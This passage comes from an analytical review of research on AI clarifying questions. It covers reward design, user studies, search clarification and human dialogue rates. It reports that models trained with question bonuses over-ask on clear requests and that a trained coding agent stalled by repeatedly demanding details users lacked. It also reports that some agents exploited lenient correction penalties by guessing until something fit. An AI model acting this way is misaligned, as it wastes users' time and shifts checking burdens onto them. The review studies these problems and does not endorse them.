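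These averages mix rules about refusals, politics and much else, so they are a poor guide to how well models follow the rule on clarification. A score for any single rule would also be imprecise. If a model complied on 16 of the rule's 20 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. Ahmed and colleagues also chose prompts to draw out both good and bad responses, so the scores are not failure rates in ordinary use. The models are also old, and OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

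The judges also apply rules too literally. One of OpenAI's rules limited models to generic safety advice in an emergency, and the judges marked responses as violations because they explained how to perform CPR. The clarification rule depends on words such as "typically" and "when feasible", and on downsides that vary by user. A judge that reads one response, without information about what the user meant or how they would have reacted, can hardly assess whether the model weighed those downsides well.

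### People act first and check afterwards

People often do something similar to stating an assumption. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations from a building game in Minecraft. An architect, who could see the target structure but could not build, gave instructions to a builder, who placed the blocks. Annotators had marked 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end" when the structure had two.

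Builders almost never asked about these phrases. Only one of the 40 occurred near the subject of a later clarifying question. Many of the phrases were harmless, as when the architect said "that's perfect" without specifying what "that" was. In other cases, the builder chose a reading, placed the blocks and then asked something like "like that?" Overall, such confirmation questions outnumbered clarifying questions, 218 to 182.

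The builders did ask when an instruction left out part of the task, for instance "what color blocks?" A guess among six colours is likely to be wrong, but when a phrase has two possible referents, the intended one is often obvious. Their choices about when to ask therefore roughly match the break-even formula.

Acting before asking sometimes led to rework. One architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the builder chose the wrong block and had to redo the work. Another told the builder to do "the same thing on the other side", which also led to extensive revision. When Madge and colleagues gave language models the same conversations, some models asked about these phrases directly. On the 16 ambiguous phrases about objects in the game, Llama 3.3 70B asked five relevant questions and the people asked none.

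That difference doesn't show that the model had better judgement, because its prompt required it to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear. Madge and colleagues did not measure whether its questions would have saved any work, and they suggest that many would have been of little use.

Acting first also works unusually well in this game. A builder can remove a misplaced block in a moment, so $k$ is small, and the architect can see the result, so $v$ is close to 1. A language model that writes a report or changes a large program has neither advantage. Its user may need several minutes of reading to find a mistake that the architect would see at a glance.

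### Why training undervalues a stated assumption

Most training setups that reward clarification end the conversation at the model's first answer and score that answer against one hidden interpretation of the user's request. If the model assumed a different interpretation, it gets the score for a wrong answer, even though a real user could have corrected it in a few words. An answer that states its assumption gets the same reward as a silent guess, so training gives the model no incentive to state it.

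Some rewards penalize answering under a stated assumption. AskBench's subtracts 2 points for any answer before the last turn, and CIGAsk's subtracts 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking a question. A penalty per word also counts against stating the assumption. Berant and colleagues score accuracy out of 100, and their middle penalty is 0.7 points per word, so adding "taking you to mean the end of 2019" would lose 5.6 points.

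These rewards can lead a model to ask when its users would rather it didn't. Suppose the model is 80% sure what the user means and always answers correctly when it understands the request. Each question carries a penalty of 0.05. Under the usual grading, an answer based on a wrong assumption scores 0, so asking scores 0.95 on average, assuming scores 0.80, and training favours asking. Now suppose the simulated user can correct a wrong assumption, with a penalty of 0.10 for each correction. Assuming then scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.98, so training favours assuming.

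That result also depends on the simulated user noticing the mistake. If it notices a share $v$ of wrong assumptions and the others score 0, the average score is

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9v$$

This is above 0.95 only if $v$ is more than about 0.83. A simulated user that knows the hidden reading and checks every answer against it has a $v$ of 1, so training with it would teach a model to make assumptions too often. To train this behaviour well, developers would need simulated users that miss errors about as often as real people do.

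A simpler change is to grade a wrong answer by how the model presented it. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, and lists uncertainty about what the user wants as a reason to hedge. A grader that followed this ranking would give a model some credit for stating its assumption, even if the assumption turned out to be wrong. But the ranking also puts "no answer" above both kinds of wrong answer, so if the grader counted a clarifying question as no answer, it could still push the model towards asking.

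In the tests of REVOIR by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, letting users correct answers cut the total number of questions and corrections by about 30% with the largest budget. It slightly increased the total with the smallest budget, where the system already asked little. Corrections therefore seem to replace questions well when a model would otherwise ask a lot. But the comparison favors corrections, because the simulated users judged every answer and a correction counted as no more burdensome than a question.

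If the penalty for corrections is too small, a model can keep guessing until something fits, leaving the user to check each guess. The agents that Yao and colleagues trained could do this, and discouraging it took a separate penalty. A reward that allows corrections therefore needs to penalize each one, and the penalty should reflect how much the user had to read before finding the mistake.

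## How do people respond to clarifying questions?

A user can correct a wrong answer only if they check it, and answering a clarifying question first may make them check less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 180 people in *Is That Clear?*.

Each participant made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Every decision had three fixed requirements, such as installation within a week. Half of the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather fit the lock themselves or pay someone, and then got a recommendation that matched their answers. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance so that, for each participant, one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. A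 flawed recommendation might let the user fit the lock themselves but include a part that takes two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | 0.003 |
| Recommendations after which people requested a change or more information | 54% | 40% | below 0.05 |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
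| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Flawed passages accepted | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Errors reported | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |

The two rows most relevant to missed errors (flawed passages accepted and errors reported) show no statistically significant difference. Participants did accept significantly more flawed recommendations unchanged when they were asked questions, but this was partly because stating their preferences got them recommendations that suited them better, so they had less reason to want changes. After flawed recommendations, 18% of responses from people who weren't asked questions included a request about preferences, compared with 11% from people who were.

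A comparison within the group that answered questions gives clearer evidence. These participants reported 23% of the errors in topics the assistant had asked about and 37% in the topic it had not asked about (p = 0.019). Zheng and colleagues suggest that discussing a topic makes it feel settled, or that people read a passage less critically when it follows their own choice. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

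General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. The questions therefore seem to have changed how people treated a particular recommendation more than their opinion of the assistant.

### When acceptance rises more than accuracy

The recommendations broke requirements equally often in both groups, so the questions could raise acceptance but not correctness. With questions, participants accepted more of both the correct and the flawed recommendations. They were no worse at telling the two apart, as the gap between the acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

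In ordinary use, a good question also makes the answer more accurate. If $e_0$ is the error rate without the question and $e_1$ the rate with it, the user ends up accepting fewer wrong answers when

$$0.52\,e_1 < 0.39\,e_0, \quad \text{or} \quad e_1 < 0.75\,e_0$$

On these figures, a question has to remove more than a quarter of the errors to make up for users checking the answer less. Asking for the year in the operating-loss example easily meets that threshold, because it cuts the error rate from 50% to 5%. A question asked only as a hedge doesn't remove enough errors. Suppose a model gets a difficult calculation wrong 40% of the time, whatever the user replies. Users would accept a wrong answer in 15.6% of conversations without a question and 20.8% with one. A needless question could therefore lead users to accept more wrong answers, as well as taking up their time.

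The acceptance rates for flawed passages alone, 57% and 66%, give a less demanding threshold of about 14% of errors. Both thresholds are rough because they come from one experiment with modest effects.

The results also suggest caution about training models on satisfaction ratings. Participants were more satisfied after answering questions, even though the recommendations contained just as many errors. Some of that satisfaction was deserved, because the recommendations fitted their preferences better, but a reward based on satisfaction would favour asking questions even when doing so did not reduce errors.

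Many of the preferences seem to have been weak. Without questions, the assistant chose at random between two options on each of three points, so all three would match a person's preferences only one time in eight. But people asked for a change based on preference after 19% of recommendations. This somewhat supports answering under an assumption when the choice matters little, although people might have asked for more changes if they had really been buying the lock.

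Zheng and colleagues chose their questions carefully. Participants rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. Pointless questions might not make people feel better understood, so the effect on checking could be smaller or reversed.

### CollabLLM and its users

COLLABLLM, the training method from Wu and colleagues, takes users into account in two parts of its reward. If $S$ is the task score, $N$ the number of tokens that the user reads and writes, and $I$ a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant is, the reward for a conversation is

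$$R = S - \min(\lambda N,\,1) + I$$

For writing documents, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, so the penalty is 0.2 for a conversation of 2,000 tokens and 0.005 for a short question and reply totaling 50 tokens. For coding and mathematics, $\lambda$ is five times higher, but the penalty stops increasing at 2,000 tokens.

By contrast, the interactivity rating encourages questions. Under the judge's instructions, the top of three levels is for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and the bottom level is for one that asks few. The reward uses a scale from 0 to 1, so if the levels are evenly spaced, moving up one level adds 0.5, as much as the penalty for 5,000 tokens of a document conversation subtracts. The judge is not instructed to lower the score for needless questions.

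A model trained with a bonus for asking clarifying questions also asked more of them when requests were clear. Wu and colleagues trained one version on coding tasks and tested it on questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

The trial with 201 people compared the trained model with an untrained version and with one whose prompt encouraged it to ask questions. Each person wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three models and rated the experience from 1 to 10.

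The reported 17.6% rise in satisfaction matches the difference between the 56.9% of people who gave the trained model's document a score of 9 or 10 and the 39.3% who did so for the untrained model's, so it is a rise in percentage points and applies to the document. Average scores differed less. In a Microsoft post about the study, Wu and colleagues report that the trained model beat the better of the two alternatives by an average of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction.

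The trained model's reported 10.4% time saving is relative to the untrained model. It saved people 15.6% of their time compared with the prompted model. The saving over the untrained model may have come from shorter replies, since the trained model wrote about a fifth less text in simulated document conversations. Wu and colleagues attribute the prompted model's slowness to unnecessary questions.

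Ratings of the untrained model fell as conversations went on, while ratings of the trained and prompted models, which asked more questions, rose. Some participants valued the questions for "making you think of things you never thought of". Others complained that the trained model asked them to repeat information they had already given, and one said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". Wu and colleagues collected 180 comments on weaknesses across the three models but do not report how many were about the models' questions.

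The trial could not test whether people would leave the conversation or ignore the questions. Participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant and were asked to make a genuine effort, for example by answering its questions.

### Programmers and a trained coding agent

Sun and colleagues tested PPP on 33 people with programming experience. Participants tried to fix the same 100 software faults with each of three agents: the PPP-trained model, the same model before training, and GPT-5. There were 300 sessions in total, or about nine per person.

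| Agent | Overall rating | Faults that participants considered fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 3.45 | 70% |
| PPP | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

The trained agent fixed almost the same number of faults as the untrained one but got a better rating. It also nearly matched GPT-5's rating while fixing far fewer faults. Sun and colleagues attribute its higher ratings mainly to how it interacted with people. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people were happier with an assistant that asked more, even when its results were no better.

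The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents. Participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of its sessions, and they often criticised the other two for asking too few. Every session started from a vague request, so the trained agent's high rate of asking is not evidence of over-asking.

People found more of the trained agent's questions hard to answer than the researchers had expected from simulated users. During training, very few questions fell into the highest-effort category. In the trial, the agent asked more high-effort questions than either alternative, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to differences between simulated and real users. Some participants also reported that the agent kept asking for details they could not provide, which is a form of stalling. Sun and colleagues do not report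 how often this happened.

Even this trial probably made the questions easier to answer than they would be in real work. Participants could read the full description of the fault and see the correct fix, while someone reporting a new fault has neither.

### Asking before answering a health question

People seem willing to wait for an answer when they don't know which details matter. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had ten people discuss their own symptoms with two assistants, one that answered immediately and then asked questions, and a second that asked at least four questions before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the second assistant, and one participant compared using it to talking to a doctor.

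A later version gave answers and questions together, and only one of ten people answered its questions directly. The answers were long, the questions appeared in different places, and some people missed them or took them as rhetorical. The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the conversation.

In a test of this design, 130 participants used both it and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary assistant that rarely asked questions, in random order and without knowing which was which. In direct comparisons, they preferred the assistant that asked questions for its helpfulness, its understanding of their goals and how well it tailored the conversation to them. They had no clear preference on efficiency, ease of use, or which assistant they would choose next time. The last result is a reason for caution, because people can find questions helpful without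 wanting them every time.

Conversation length also varied with the type of request. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with the assistant that asked clarifying questions and 3.29 with the other. Conversations on other health topics were somewhat shorter with the assistant that asked, though this could be due to chance. Sayres and colleagues did not check whether the answers were medically better. The two assistants also differed in layout, so the preference cannot be attributed to the questions alone.

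### Questions in search

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) draws on more than 74.6 million occasions when the search engine Bing showed a clarifying question above its results, with up to five answers to click. People could ignore the question and go straight to the results. This resembles a language model answering under a stated assumption, because in both cases the user gets something useful without having to reply.

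*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that specific questions draw more clicks than general ones. People also respond more to questions about queries with several aspects, such as the symptoms or treatment of an illness, than to those about queries with several meanings, possibly because the search results often make the intended meaning obvious. In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), questions with three to five suggested answers were more useful than questions with two.

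Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which good questions led people to explore more and search better, while poor ones hindered the search. This harm can be hard to detect from click counts, because someone who ignores a question may have found it irritating or may not have needed it.

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured when people stop answering. They gave paid participants a product to find in an online shop. The system asked yes-or-no questions about it and updated a grid of 16 products after each reply. It silently corrected mistaken replies from one group of 53 people and used the replies of another group of 48 as given.

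| Result | Mistakes corrected | Replies taken at face value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of questions answered | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Would use the system again | 61% | 40% |

People tolerated many questions when each one visibly brought them closer to the product. When wrong replies misled the system, people answered more questions and were more likely to give up. Fatigue therefore seems to depend on progress as well as the number of questions. Similarly, the annotators who checked the user-attention cost found useless questions more tiring than long ones.

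The study also reports how long people took to reply to a simple question, which few studies measure. The median was about 5 seconds and the average about 7. An open question, or one that interrupts other work, would presumably take longer.

Between 12% and 17% of the replies contradicted the product's description, and in nearly 10% of cases people were unsure. If replies are wrong 15% of the time, a question with two possible answers may be useless to a model that is already fairly confident. Suppose the model is 90% sure of one reading and the user's reply points to the other. The chance that the first reading is right is then

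$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.15}{0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.85} = 0.61$$

The model should keep its original interpretation whatever the user replies, so asking doesn't help. A simulated user that always replies correctly would make the same question look worthwhile.

Mistakes are probably rarer when people describe something they actually want, since these participants were recalling a product the researchers had assigned. The rate also varies between studies. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), a smaller test of a similar system, people answered 15 questions on average, 95% of them correctly.

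### How often people ask each other

The rate at which people ask each other for clarification might serve as a target for models. In *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) studied 15 conversations in which one person guided another through a virtual world, and found that 6.5% of the turns were clarification requests. Earlier researchers had found rates of 3.1% in a collection of general conversation and meetings, 4.6% in phone calls to a travel agent, and 5.8% when one person told another how to build a model plane.

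Benotti and Blackburn suggest several reasons for the higher rate in the virtual world. The person following instructions lacked information that the guide had, and both could immediately see whether an action had worked. Some actions were also irreversible, and the pair earned less if they pressed a wrong button. These reasons fit the asking rule. But the four collections differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

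The 6.5% figure is a poor target for a language model. These conversations averaged over 750 turns, with about 50 clarification requests each. If a user sends a request, gets one clarifying question, replies and receives an answer, a quarter of the turns are clarification requests, even though the question may be worth asking. The human figures also include requests such as "What did you say?", which a model reading text does not need. And they leave out much of the checking that people do by acting first and asking afterwards, as the builders in Minecraft did.

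### Real and simulated users

Simulated users differ in how much human behaviour they reproduce. The simulated user that trained COLLABLLM was instructed to be vague at first, put in little effort and sometimes make mistakes. It could also end the conversation if it decided the assistant could not help. But it had to supply any details the assistant asked for, and it was not instructed to tire of questions. In Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's study, by contrast, a third of the people whose replies went uncorrected stopped because they were tired.

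Whether a model asks needless questions depends only on the request and the model's reply, so researchers can measure it without human participants. They need participants to find out how much a needless question bothers people, whether people answer it correctly, and what they do next. The table shows which claims researchers have tested with participants.

| Claim | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
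| People can prefer an assistant that asks more | Tested in writing, programming and health conversations |
| Answering questions makes people check less | Tested in one experiment, with mixed results on missed errors |
| People stop when questions seem irrelevant or tiring | Tested in product search, using the reasons people gave |
| Useless questions are more tiring than long ones | Annotators judged finished conversations but did not answer the questions |
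| Clarification training can make a model stall | A few complaints; the measurements come from simulation |
| A question budget spares users effort at little loss | None; tested only with simulated users |
| Correcting a stated assumption is easier than answering a question | No direct comparison |

None of these studies deliberately gave people needless questions about clear requests while leaving them free to leave the conversation. Zheng and colleagues screened out poor questions, and Sun and colleagues started every session with a vague request, so the favourable ratings come mostly from situations where a question was worth asking. The ratings are good evidence that people accept useful questions, but developers cannot use them to decide how heavily to penalise needless ones.
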